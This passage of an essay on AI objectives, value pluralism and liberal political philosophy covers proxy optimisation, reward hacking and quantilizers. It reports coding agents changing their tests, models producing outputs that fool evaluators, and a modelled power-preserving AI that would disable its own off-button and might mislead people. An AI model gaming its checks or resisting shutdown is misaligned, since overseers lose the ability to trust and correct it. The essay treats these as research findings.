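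Spending everything on happiness destroys all the value if value is the product of the goods, but only about 42 per cent if it is the sum of their square roots. If the goods were perfect substitutes, so that value was h + f + v, no value would be lost. Yudkowsky's examples resemble the product, and Forethought also multiplies uncertain factors when it estimates how good the future will be.

The loss also grows with the number of goods. If total value is the sum of the square roots of the resources given to each of *n* goods, putting everything into one good achieves 1/√n of the possible value, which is 32 per cent for ten goods and 10 per cent for a hundred. So maximising a single good could lose most of the available value even if no good were essential.

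These percentages depend on more than how the divisions are ranked. Squaring the sum of roots keeps the same ranking but raises the loss from 42 to 67 per cent. A pluralist has to consider gambles to choose between the two measures. A loss of 42 per cent means the all-happiness future is better than a 57 per cent chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. Someone who would rather take that gamble thinks the goods are harder to replace than the sum of roots implies.

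### Goods that resist a single scale

Both formulas assume that one number can express the combined value of several goods. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks this is often false. Suppose one future has great freedom but little variety, another has the reverse, and neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, making everyone in the first slightly happier would make it better than the second, but people may still find that neither is better. Chang concludes that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and that people can reasonably choose between them by committing to one of the goods. Critics reply that it may only be vague which of the three usual relations holds.

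In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), Larry Temkin doubts even that "better than" is transitive. Two years of torture seem less bad than a much longer period of slightly milder pain. Repeating that step many times leads to an extremely long life with one extra mosquito bite a month. Each step seems to make the life worse, but the last life seems far better than the first. Temkin thinks this happens because duration matters most when two pains are nearly alike, and severity when they are very different. No value function can reproduce this pattern, because ranking by numbers is always transitive.

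If either philosopher is right, adding more goods to a formula will not make it rank every possible future correctly. But someone with a cyclical ranking can trade in circles and never settle on an option, and parity doesn't tell a civilisation which future to pick. Pluralists who still want a formula can hope that the largest differences remain comparable. Even if freedom and variety are on a par, a future with plenty of both is better than an otherwise similar one with neither.

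### Leaving a good out

Designers who try to combine the goods may still omit some, because they forget them or cannot measure them. The computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). A person cares about several attributes of the world and builds a robot whose objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources make it impossible to raise them all indefinitely. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as possible.

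Suppose the objective includes happiness but not freedom. As long as any freedom remains, the robot can raise its score by removing a little and putting the resources this releases into happiness, even though the objective doesn't penalise freedom. So if the robot ever reaches a final state, every attribute missing from the objective must be at its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that true value can fall below any chosen level, given two further conditions. Moving the world far enough in any direction must either be impossible or bring true value below any chosen level, and some omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. They give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but they include only revenue and engagement in its objective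 because these are easier to measure. True value rises at first and then falls steeply, as the system reduces diversity and well-being for ever smaller gains in revenue and engagement.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows that the theorem promises less than it seems to. In his example, a world with *x* units of happiness and *y* of beauty has value x + y, neither amount can be negative, and resources allow any combination for which

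2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best world has about 3.32 units of each good and a value of 6.64. An AI that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This outcome is worse than a starting point with 3 units of each, but better than one with 2 units of each. The damage is limited because beauty cannot fall below zero. Neth adds that the theorem excludes any theory with a limit on how bad a world can be, such as the symmetric form of the Saturation View.

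Neth proposes a different condition, which is that some good omitted from an AI's objective is above its minimum today, and any feasible world with that good at its minimum would be worse than today's. If so, an AI that maximises the incomplete objective will eventually leave things worse than if it had done nothing. The condition plausibly holds in his example of a university department that maximises its number of publications and stops caring whether the papers are any good.

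A civilisation that is about to gain vastly more resources could spend them all on one good and still end up better off than before. Suppose a world's value is the sum of the square roots of the resources spent on each of three goods, one of which is happiness. Ten units split equally are worth 5.5, while 1,000 units spent entirely on happiness are worth 31.6. The later world is better, but it falls 42 per cent short of the 54.8 that 1,000 units would be worth if split equally. People who compared it only with the past would see progress and miss this shortfall.

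### The right list with the wrong weights

An objective that includes every good can still be dangerous. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied objectives that include everything people care about but trade the goods off at different rates than people do. They proved that for any feasible world in which no good can increase unless another decreases, some objective of this kind ranks that world above all others. An AI with that objective would aim for that world, however bad people thought it was. In their example, a restaurant AI's objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the AI serves as many cheap meals as possible and lets satisfaction fall to nothing.

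The three goods make the point more sharply. Suppose true value is the product, but an AI maximises

1.01 × h + f + v.

This objective includes every good and gives them almost equal weight, yet the AI will spend all 10 units on happiness, and true value will be zero. If it instead maximises h² × f × v, which gives happiness twice its proper weight, it will spend 5 units on happiness and 2.5 on each of the others, keeping 84 per cent of the possible value. Doubling a weight loses far less value here than treating the goods as substitutes for one another when they aren't.

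Cross and colleagues also found that an objective can agree with human values almost everywhere and still be disastrous. They describe an AI that controls two railway switches and whose objective agrees with human values on three of the four possible settings. Its highest score goes to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. A strong optimiser would choose that setting every time, though a weak one might seldom do so.

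Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information an objective needs to contain before it is safe to maximise. An untrained robot that moves at random falls over and does little harm, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit it. They count an AI's performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two. Under their assumptions, a fixed objective that avoids catastrophe must contain at least

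D ÷ p

bits of information about what people want. Here D measures how far the threshold lies above the performance of an agent with an arbitrary goal, and *p* is the best average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome. When *p* is tiny, the designer can't know which outcomes will be attainable, so the objective has to judge a great many of them correctly.

For example, suppose performance runs from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.5, the benchmark for an arbitrary goal is 0.01, and *p* is one in a trillion. The objective must then contain about 2.3 trillion bits, or 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic cases to need far more. But their main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An extension allows perfect generalisation within groups of outcomes, but none between groups. People generalise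 much more flexibly, and a system that learned to do the same might need far less information than the bound implies.

### Futures that pass inspection

A civilisation could try to avoid formulas by having an AI propose complete futures for people to inspect. In 2014 the researcher Stuart Armstrong warned that people might choose a "siren world", a future that a hostile designer has made irresistible to inspectors while hiding something terrible where they don't look. A similar problem can arise without any intent to deceive. If people search through enough futures for the one that looks best, they are likely to find one that is exceptional mainly at looking good. Armstrong called such futures "marketing worlds".

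Suppose one candidate in a million is excellent and scores 90 on inspection, one in a billion is worthless but scores 99, and all the others score below 90. A search through ten million candidates will find about ten excellent ones and has only a 1 per cent chance of finding a worthless one that beats them. A search through a trillion will find about a thousand worthless ones, and one of them will get the top score. The inspectors are equally careful in both cases, but the larger search is more likely to include one of their rare mistakes.

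According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of selecting strongly for high scores on a measure depends on how common extreme errors in the measure are, compared with extreme successes at the real goal. As such errors become more common, stronger selection first stops helping and then does harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the training of current AI models. Early on, high scores go with real quality, but under stronger optimisation, models move towards unfamiliar kinds of output that look good to the evaluator without doing what the developers wanted.

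### Doubts about fragility

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the effects of AI, doubts that value is so fragile that small errors would ruin the future. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she objects that Yudkowsky's examples remove a component of value entirely, whereas an AI that learns from a lot of data is more likely to get each component slightly wrong. A face without a nose looks nothing like a normal face, but programs that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Grace also notes that people's values differ, perhaps even after long reflection. If small differences in values were enough to ruin the future, a future that followed someone else's values would be nearly worthless too.

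The table of divisions gives Grace some support, because even under the product, a civilisation that spends 5 units on happiness instead of 3.33 keeps most of the value. But her argument is stronger for an AI that imitates human choices than for one that searches for the highest-scoring future. In the comparison with faces, the program generates typical examples of what it has learned. When researchers search instead for the image that a recognition program scores highest, they can get patterns that people don't recognise as anything.

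Cross and colleagues concede that they have shown only that disastrous objectives exist, and that some of their proofs use objectives that are not very natural. Estimating how likely disastrous objectives are would require knowing which objectives training tends to produce. A common suggestion is that training favours simpler ones, but how simple an objective is depends on the language used to describe it, so disaster would seem likely under some choices of language and unlikely under others.

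Another doubt is whether anyone will build a strict maximiser. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that systems based on language models are poor candidates. They choose each step of an answer for its plausibility, given what people have written, so many implicit values shape the result at once. A model asked to design the most productive possible paperclip factory will not propose using human bodies as raw material. Forcing it to maximise a single function would remove much of the flexibility that makes it useful, and would require it to evaluate more possible consequences than any computer could.

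An AI can do a lot of damage if it searches well enough to find the errors in its objective. It doesn't have to find the exact maximum of a function over all possible futures, which Heylighen is probably right to say no AI will do. Marklund and colleagues, for example, cite reports of coding agents that changed the tests they had to pass. The maximiser might also be an institution. If a government used language models only to draft plans, and chose the one out of billions that scored highest on a formula, the models' many implicit values would offer limited protection.

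### What the remedies cost

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed building AI that optimises only up to a point. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a maximiser that makes money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those of human traders, and picks at random from, say, the best tenth according to its objective. No action is then more than ten times as likely as it would be from a human trader, so if an ordinary trader has one chance in a million of causing a crash, the quantilizer has at most one in 100,000.

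Choosing at random among all futures that score above a threshold would help avoid those that look better than they are. Suppose a search through a trillion candidates finds about a million excellent futures that score 90 and about a thousand worthless ones that score 99. A random choice among those scoring at least 90 would yield an excellent future 99.9 per cent of the time, whereas choosing the highest score would always yield a worthless one.

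The example of the three goods shows the harm of optimising only one. Suppose value is the product of the three amounts, all ways of dividing the 10 units are equally likely at the start, and the AI's objective includes only happiness. The AI picks at random from the divisions with the most happiness.

| Divisions it picks from | Average value | Per cent of best |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 16.7 | 45 |
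| Top 69 per cent | 19.3 | 52 |
| Top half | 18.1 | 49 |
| Top 10 per cent | 6.2 | 17 |
| Top 1 per cent | 0.8 | 2 |
| Only the highest | 0 | 0 |

Mild optimisation does better than a random choice because it avoids divisions with hardly any happiness, but strong optimisation does much worse. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information an objective can contain about what people want, there is usually some objective within that limit that, optimised to some degree, does better than acting without information. But in this example even the best degree of optimisation loses almost half of the possible value, and the designers could find it only if they already knew the true value function.

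Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects limits of this kind to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that designers can always improve results by narrowing the selection, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. Nothing in particular would make a quantilizer build successors that are quantilizers. The method also needs a supply of ordinary actions that are mostly safe, but there are no precedents for settling other star systems.

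Another remedy, proposed by Eckersley, is to make an AI uncertain about its objective. Suppose an AI gives some probability to the view that value is the product of the three goods and the rest to the view that only happiness matters. It scales both views so that the best division is worth 1, and it maximises expected value. If the probability of the product view is below about 37 per cent, the AI still puts everything into happiness. Just above that threshold, it gives 5 units to happiness and 2.5 to each of the others. So uncertainty protects the neglected goods only if the AI gives the product view enough probability, and the threshold depends on how it scales the two views. A firmer rule could reserve 2 units each for freedom and variety, but it would lose 40 per cent of the value if only happiness mattered.

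People could also revise the objective as they learn. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a procedure in which the robot repeatedly shifts resources from the attributes where they currently do least good to those where they do most, and leaves everything else unchanged. Under their assumptions, this leads to the best feasible world. Neth objects that people would have to measure every good and know how much each matters at every stage. If they could do that, they would hardly have needed an incomplete objective. He suggests stopping whenever things start to get worse, which requires less knowledge but doesn't guarantee improvement.

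Both methods also need an AI that accepts correction and a world that changes slowly enough for people to react. Space probes launched at close to the speed of light would not meet the second requirement, because a corrected objective could take millions of years to reach them. Some researchers would instead have an AI protect people's power to pursue their own goals. Its designers would still have to define power, though they would not have to list the goods.

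The most direct way to avoid optimising only one good is to include several in the objective. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, consider PERMA, a psychological measure of well-being that covers positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. An AI that maximised PERMA would have little reason to paralyse people's faces into permanent smiles or put electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres. But it might secretly kill most of humanity until the few survivors, who knew nothing about the killing, all flourished. Aliman and Kester therefore propose an objective that reflects how people today respond to the whole course of events, not just the final outcome. That would count strongly against the killing, but it would also give weight to present prejudices unless people kept revising the objective, as Aliman and Kester recommend.

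Each good added to the list also creates more ways to be wrong. Heylighen gives the example of someone who compares products by 24 criteria and cannot say whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. Simply adding up 24 criteria requires setting 23 relative weights, and allowing every pair to interact requires 276 more numbers.

A longer list of goods also leads to a large loss if the pluralist is mistaken. If only happiness matters, dividing the 10 units equally among happiness, freedom and variety wastes two-thirds of the possible value. If value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, a civilisation that puts all 10 units into happiness loses 42 per cent, which is less than the pluralist risks. The hedonist's mistake is the worse one only if the goods are much harder to substitute for one another, as when value is the product of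 the amounts.

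## Letting free people find out what is good

Even with a longer list of goods and better weights, someone still has to write the objective. Liberals would rather protect people's freedom to find out for themselves which lives are good, and accept whatever future results. Their arguments are much older than transformative AI, and some apply to it better than others.

### Experiments in living

The Prussian reformer Wilhelm von Humboldt, in *Of the Individual Man* (1792), held that the purpose of human life is to develop one's powers as fully and harmoniously as possible. He thought this required freedom and also a variety of situations, because even a free person develops less when everyone's circumstances are alike. He believed that freedom constantly produces variety, so in a sense the two requirements are one.

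In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill built on Humboldt. Mill's case for "different experiments of living" rests partly on what a society learns from them, and that part weakens if an AI can predict the results. But Mill also thought that individuality is part of well-being, whatever anyone learns from it. He thought that choosing one's own way of life requires observing, reasoning, deciding and sticking to the decision, abilities that grow only with use, whereas letting others choose it requires only imitation. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, and thought that replacing people with them would be a considerable loss.

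This second argument holds even if an AI knows which life would suit each person best, because people who were simply given that life would miss out on choosing it. A totalist can accept this and count choosing as part of welfare. Suppose a life is worth 95 if someone else assigns it and 100 if the person living it chooses it. The total view then favours choice, but it also favours copying whoever chooses best and rerunning the same decision as often as possible.

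### Knowledge that no planner has

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners lack the knowledge they need because it is scattered among many people. A shipper knows which boats are sailing half-empty this week, and an estate agent knows which houses have just become available. Statistics leave out such details because they lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices let people use one another's knowledge without collecting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of people use less of it, though few of them know why it became scarce.

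Hayek's argument also applies to goals, because only individuals know how much each of their goals matters to them. But part of the difficulty he described was getting information to the planner, which computers have made easier. The owner of the hardware that runs a digital mind might be able to read the mind's preferences directly. Hayek's argument is stronger for knowledge that doesn't exist yet, such as whether someone will enjoy a way of life that nobody has tried.

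According to an article in Mises Wire, a libertarian online magazine, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge by rational methods, because anyone who could predict a future discovery would already have made it. Since the growth of knowledge influences the course of history, he concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either.

The argument rules out less than it may seem to. Someone can predict that medicine will improve without knowing which drugs chemists will find. Popper's proof concerned predictors that try to foresee their own results, so a far more capable AI might still foresee what people will discover. A value function also only ranks possible futures and doesn't predict which one will happen. The total view can rank futures that contain unheard-of ways of life, provided someone can measure the welfare in them. A theory that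 depends on how similar experiences are is harder to apply, because it requires comparing kinds of experience that nobody has yet had or imagined.

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick described a society that would let people keep searching for what is good. He proposed that people should be free to found any community that others will join, and free to leave it. A minimal state would protect their rights and favour no community over another. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) calls this a "meta-utopia", since it makes room for many utopias. Nozick thought people as different as Elizabeth Taylor and Bertrand Russell were unlikely to share an ideal community. A community could be as strict as a monastery, as long as its members could leave.

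Nozick contrasted designing a society with filtering, which means trying many arrangements and letting people abandon the ones they dislike. Filtering doesn't require knowing in advance which society is best, but people who leave need somewhere to go. If the first settlers beyond the solar system claim all the available resources, later dissenters will have nowhere to found a community. A digital mind that wants to leave also needs other hardware to run on and permission to transfer itself. Nozick's state would therefore have to do more than protect people from force.

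### The Cosmos Institute's critique

The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* (2026) applies these arguments to the Saturation View, on which similar experiences add less and less value as they multiply. The institute, which supports technologists interested in philosophy, agrees with MacAskill that a future of varied lives is better than one of copies, but thinks he has misunderstood why. In its view, people find out what is worth caring about by living in different ways and arguing about the results, so variety is a by-product of freedom and a condition for creating value rather than an end in itself.

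The Cosmos Institute's essay mainly criticizes the map of possible experiences. MacAskill admits that he chose the map's structure to produce the rankings he wants, so the Institute objects that the calculation only returns the intuitions of one philosopher and his collaborators. Unlike values that a society reaches by deliberation, values built into a formula have not survived objections from many people. The essay compares MacAskill's method to what Popper called historicism, the belief that a theory can predict the course of human affairs.

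That comparison doesn't quite fit, since MacAskill ranks futures without forecasting any. The essay also exaggerates when it warns that a cap on suffering could make a billion tortured lives count the same as a trillion. If saturation is as slow as MacAskill suggests, the trillion would count almost exactly a thousand times as much. The institute accepts that some futures are much better than others, so it too needs some basis for comparing them. One reader asked whether it was against all top-down theorising, and doubted that not thinking would be better.

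The objection to the map is more serious. A draft theory can start from its author's intuitions, but a civilisation that fixed the map before filling the universe would give those intuitions enormous power over people who had no chance to dispute them. This is a good reason not to govern by the formula, though the formula might still rank futures correctly.

### Separate persons and large totals

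Liberals also object to adding one person's gains to another person's losses. Someone who has a painful operation this year to be healthy next year is compensated by their own later health. John Rawls complained in 1971 that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, where the person who suffers and the person who gains are different people. Nozick added that there is no larger social being who enjoys the total.

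Nozick therefore treated rights as limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a better outcome. On this view, a government may not frame one innocent person even to prevent five other wrongful imprisonments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he still held late in life that respect for such negative rights is the only part of ethics that a society may enforce.

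In Forethought's reply to comments on his draft, MacAskill suggests that the boundaries between persons may not matter much morally. Many people would refuse a life that repeated their single best moment for ever, even if they never got bored. If all beings are in some sense living one life, he argues, the universe shouldn't repeat one moment either. Rawls objected to treating many people's lives as one, though MacAskill does this to defend variety rather than adding up welfare.

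Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, can answer the appeal to rights with what Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, call the stakes-sensitivity argument. When enough value is at stake, it outweighs other moral considerations, as people often accept in wars and natural disasters. Estimates of the expected number of future people range from 10¹⁴ to 10⁴⁵, so enormous value is at stake in choosing between institutions that shape the distant future, and that value should largely decide the choice. Even Nozick allowed that preventing "catastrophic moral horrors" might override rights. Barrett and Schmidt cite Nick Bostrom's example of a technology that would let anyone build a weapon of mass destruction at home, which might justify watching everybody all the time.

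In *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, Heikkinen (2022) denies that large stakes always have this effect. The usual examples, such as lying to a murderer to save ten lives, are misleading because they set a minor right against claims at least as strong. Suppose instead that letting one person die would prevent every broken fingernail in the history of the universe. The total harm prevented could be arbitrarily large, but no one spared a broken fingernail has a claim nearly as strong as the dying person's claim to be saved.

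On non-aggregative views, one must always meet the strongest individual claim. On partially aggregative views, the number of people matters only when their claims are similar enough, so saving ten people from severe disability may outweigh saving one from death. Heikkinen applies both to a donor who can either pay for one life-saving treatment now or set up a foundation that will treat a million minor ailments over hundreds of years. Longtermists who add up benefits would choose the foundation, but on both of the other views the donor should save the life.

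These views would protect people against some of the worst trades that the total view allows. If hedonium consists of separate moments of bliss, no moment has a claim comparable to a human's claim not to be killed for resources. But on partially aggregative views, the claims of a trillion future people facing torture are strong enough to add together, so such views don't rule out restricting people today to prevent such catastrophes.

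Risk creates a further difficulty. Heikkinen uses a case in which a million children will die without vaccination. One vaccine gives each child a 1 per cent risk of death, and the other will certainly kill 10,000 children whom doctors can already identify. The first seems clearly better, although the expected number of deaths is the same. Anti-aggregationists can explain this by judging each person's claim by their prospects before the outcome is known.

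But then whether an act is permissible can depend on who knows what. Suppose a drug would cure a billion people's headaches but kill one of them at random, and everyone would gladly take a one-in-a-billion risk of death to cure their own. Giving out the drug is permissible, but becomes wrong once someone learns who will die. Heikkinen acknowledges that anti-aggregative views face severe problems with risk and repeated choices, and recommends that longtermists argue openly against these views, because any compromise would give up too much of longtermism.

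### Sen's theorem

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that even a very small amount of personal liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the first is better. He showed that no method of ranking outcomes can satisfy this principle and give at least two people some liberty if it must also work whatever people prefer and never rank outcomes in a circle. A person has some liberty in this sense if their own preference settles the ranking of at least one pair of outcomes that differ only in something personal to them.

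His example concerns a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, then a scandalous novel, and two people he called Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good, and his second choice is to read it himself.

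If Prude may decide whether he reads a book, "nobody" is better than "Prude reads". If Lewd may decide whether he reads one, "Lewd reads" is better than "nobody". But both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by Pareto it is better. The ranking is now a circle:

Prude reads > Lewd reads > nobody > Prude reads.

Since the method must work for all preferences, the same circle can arise whenever the two people's personal pairs have one outcome in common. If the pairs have none in common, let Prude decide between *x* and *y*, and Lewd between *z* and *w*. Suppose Prude's order, from best to worst, is *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, and Lewd's is *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Prude's preference makes *x* better than *y*, and Lewd's makes *z* better than *w*. Both prefer *y* to *z* and *w* to *x*, so

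x > y > z > w > x.

If both people have the right to settle the same pair of options, their rights conflict whenever they disagree about which is better. No method can therefore meet all of Sen's conditions.

The theorem is about preferences, but it also applies to welfare if people are better off when they get what they prefer. Suppose the welfare levels are as follows.

| Outcome | Prude | Lewd | Total |
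|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Prude reads | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Lewd reads | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The total view puts "Prude reads" first and "Lewd reads" last, which overrides both men's decisions about their own reading. Any other formula that rises with each person's welfare must override at least one of those decisions. The welfare numbers also leave out the information that would justify respecting them. If the three outcomes were instead three routes for a new road, the numbers could be the same, but neither man would have a right to decide between any of the routes.

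One response is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives. A hedonist would find this difficult, because Prude's distress at Lewd's reading is as real as any other pain. Digital minds could make the problem much larger. If a billion minds each lost 0.01 units of welfare whenever Lewd opened the book, the total loss of ten million units would outweigh any pleasure he could get from it.

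Nozick's answer was to take rights out of the ranking. People exercise their rights, which rules out some outcomes, and society ranks only those that remain. Prude and Lewd each decide whether to read, so only Lewd reads, though both would have preferred that only Prude did. They could agree to swap if they trusted each other to keep the bargain. This answer protects liberty by accepting that free people will sometimes reach an outcome that is worse for all of them.

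### Counting options

Counting freedom in a value function requires a way to measure it. In 1990, the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three axioms for comparing sets of options by the freedom they offer. Under these axioms, all sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since they leave no choice. Two different options offer more freedom than either alone. Adding the same new option to two sets never changes how they compare.

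Together these axioms imply that one set offers more freedom than another exactly when it has more options. To see why, take four options *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The sets {a} and {c} offer equal freedom, so adding *b* to both means that {a, b} and {c, b} do too. Likewise, {b} and {d} offer equal freedom, so adding *c* to both means that {c, b} and {c, d} do too. Therefore {a, b} offers the same freedom as {c, d}, and all sets of two options offer the same freedom. The same method works for larger sets.

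Pattanaik and Xu recognised that this result is hard to accept. A choice between a train and a blue car seems to offer more freedom than one between a red car and a blue car, but the axioms rank them equally. Sen objected that counting options also ignores their quality, so three dreadful options give as much freedom as three excellent ones. A better measure could give less weight to options that resemble one another, but someone would have to decide how similar any two options are, so a liberal who rejected MacAskill's map of experiences would need a map of options instead.

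Even if freedom could be measured perfectly, adding it to the total would not make it a right, because a maximiser could still trade it for welfare. Suppose each person contributes their welfare plus ten times the base-2 logarithm of their number of options. Someone with eight options then contributes 30 units for freedom. A maximiser would take away all but one of those options whenever doing so raised other people's welfare by more than 30 units in total.

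### An AI that preserves human power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, August 2026) proposes building a measure of freedom into an AI's objective in a way that makes such trades harder. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The AI has a model of how people would act if they had each goal, and estimates how likely they would be to succeed. It doesn't try to learn what anyone actually wants.

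For each person, the measure gives every possible goal a score C between 0 and 1. This is the probability that the person would achieve the goal, with a discount for delay. The person's power is

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + …),

measured in bits. Someone who can achieve any one of four goals for certain has 2 bits of power. Someone with an even chance of achieving any one of eight has only 1 bit, because squaring the scores rewards reliability. When success is certain, the measure ranks people just as Pattanaik and Xu's rule would, by the number of goals within reach.

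The measure therefore also has the problem of similar options. "Visit the seaside" counts once if it is one goal, but if the designers divide it into eight goals, one for each beach, someone who can reach any beach has 3 bits of power from the seaside alone. Heitzig and Potham accept that a poor choice of goals or level of detail could mislead the system.

The combined power of a population is

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …),

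where ξ controls how much priority the least powerful receive. The table shows the result for Ann and Ben when ξ is 1.

| Ann's power | Ben's power | Sum | Combined power P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | −0.09 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | just below 0 |

However powerful Ben becomes, his gain can't make up for Ann falling from 2 bits to none. But unlike Nozick's rights, this protection holds only if the number of people who gain is small enough. If the others start from one bit each, their gains can't compensate for one person losing their last bit as long as there are at most 2^ξ − 1 of them, which is 1,023 if ξ is 10. Protecting one person against gains for a billion others requires a ξ of about 30, and a larger civilisation would need a higher value.

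The full objective also combines power over time, favouring steady power over alternating highs and lows, and penalises uncertainty. It discounts the future too, so power in the very distant future counts for almost nothing. The AI usually chooses high-scoring actions, but not always the highest-scoring one, because the measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power.

Heitzig and Potham worked out how the AI would behave in several simple models. It would offer people many options, but no more than they could handle. In one model, a person chooses the option they want about 20 times as often as any particular wrong one, and the AI offers about 19 options. It would also ask for confirmation. If people make mistakes 10 per cent of the time and delay does little harm, the AI asks once more before it carries out an irreversible order. It would make binding promises, because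 people plan better when they know what it will do. In most versions of another model, it would let people pause it but would disable the button that destroys it, because people who destroyed it would permanently lose its help.

That last result should worry a liberal, because people who can't get rid of a helper depend on it, however many goals it lets them achieve. The AI might also mislead people about one another if that made cooperation easier, and might gain more power for itself than it gave them. These are deductions and informal predictions, not observations of a working system. Heitzig and Potham plan to develop methods for larger models and call for independent attempts to find faults.

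The proposal also leaves open who counts as human and how to deal with changing populations, for which its formula gives odd answers. When ξ is 1, one person with 2 bits of power scores 2, two such people score 1, and four score 0. Creating a person lowers the score unless it makes others more powerful, and the score grows without limit as the number of people falls to zero. Within a fixed group, killing someone would still count against the AI, because the victim's power would collapse. But the measure can't be used to decide whether a civilisation should create digital minds, or how many.

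### When free people choose alike

Freedom may not produce variety. Mill feared this because he saw people in free countries growing alike. Education gave them the same ideas, while trade and better transport gave them the same surroundings and ambitions. Even without a tyrant, public opinion also pressed them to conform.

Forethought raises a version of this worry about beings who can choose almost any life. If they all look for the best life for themselves, they may all find the same one. Variety would then be a public good, something that benefits everyone but nobody has enough reason to provide alone.

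Suppose a thousand people can choose the most popular life, worth 100 units to each person, or an unusual one worth 95. Suppose everyone values variety, so that each person considers the world 0.02 units better for every unusual life in it. Someone who switches to an unusual life loses 5 units and gains 0.02, so nobody switches. But if all thousand chose different unusual lives, each would have 95 units from their own life and 20 from the variety, for a total of 115.

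Liberals can offer several answers. The first is that the best life differs from person to person. Mill compared choosing a life to buying boots, which have to fit the wearer. This is a good answer for human beings, but engineers could design digital minds so that the same life is best for all of them. The second is that people can make agreements. If the thousand sign a contract that takes effect only when everyone has signed, each signature makes the difference between 100 and 115. But a few might hold out for a bribe, and Nozick's state couldn't compel them to sign. Third, liberals who accept taxes for parks and museums could also accept subsidies for unusual ways of life, which would pay people to differ but let them choose how.

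All these agreements depend on people wanting variety. If none of the thousand people cares about it, they have no reason to give up 5 units each. On the Cosmos Institute's view, it is also hard to say what they have lost by freely choosing the same life. Mill could answer that people notice their own faults by meeting others unlike themselves, so people in a uniform society stop learning. If they have nothing left to learn, only someone who values variety for its own sake can still object.

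### People without a say

Letting people alive today choose freely also leaves out most of the people their choices will affect. Future people can't yet vote, buy anything or leave a community. Barrett and Schmidt note that some political philosophers regard this as a form of domination, because earlier generations have unchecked power over later ones. Anyone who values freedom for its own sake has reason to care about future people's freedom too, and so to limit what the first settlers of space may claim. Some countries have appointed officials to speak for future generations, although these officials can only guess what those generations will want.

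Digital minds are a harder case because someone may choose their desires. A company that creates a mind delighted to serve it frustrates none of the mind's wishes, and a right to leave doesn't help a mind that never wants to. A possible reply draws on Mill, who held that people have no more character than a steam engine unless their desires are their own, developed through their own experience. A liberal could therefore require that new minds be able to question and change the desires they start with. Human parents shape their children's desires too, so the rule would need a limit on how much shaping is acceptable.

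Liberals could also extend Mill's exception for harm to others, and forbid creating minds whose lives would be miserable. They would still have to decide which systems are conscious and how to represent new minds politically. If every copy has a vote, whoever can afford the most hardware can win an election by copying a supporter, but making copies share one vote may leave a million minds with almost no say even after they have diverged. A liberal constitution would have to settle these questions before the new minds could take part in the decision.

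## Keeping the future open and stable

A society that can't yet answer such questions could try to avoid settling them for good. It would aim to be safe, to keep learning, and to remain able to choose among many futures. People can support this aim without agreeing on the total view, the Saturation View or any other theory of value, because it leaves the choice between theories to people who have had longer to think.

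### The long reflection and viatopia

MacAskill and Toby Ord promoted an early version called the "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be. In early discussions, this could take ten thousand years or more. MacAskill now thinks it might be much quicker, because superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every field) could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time.

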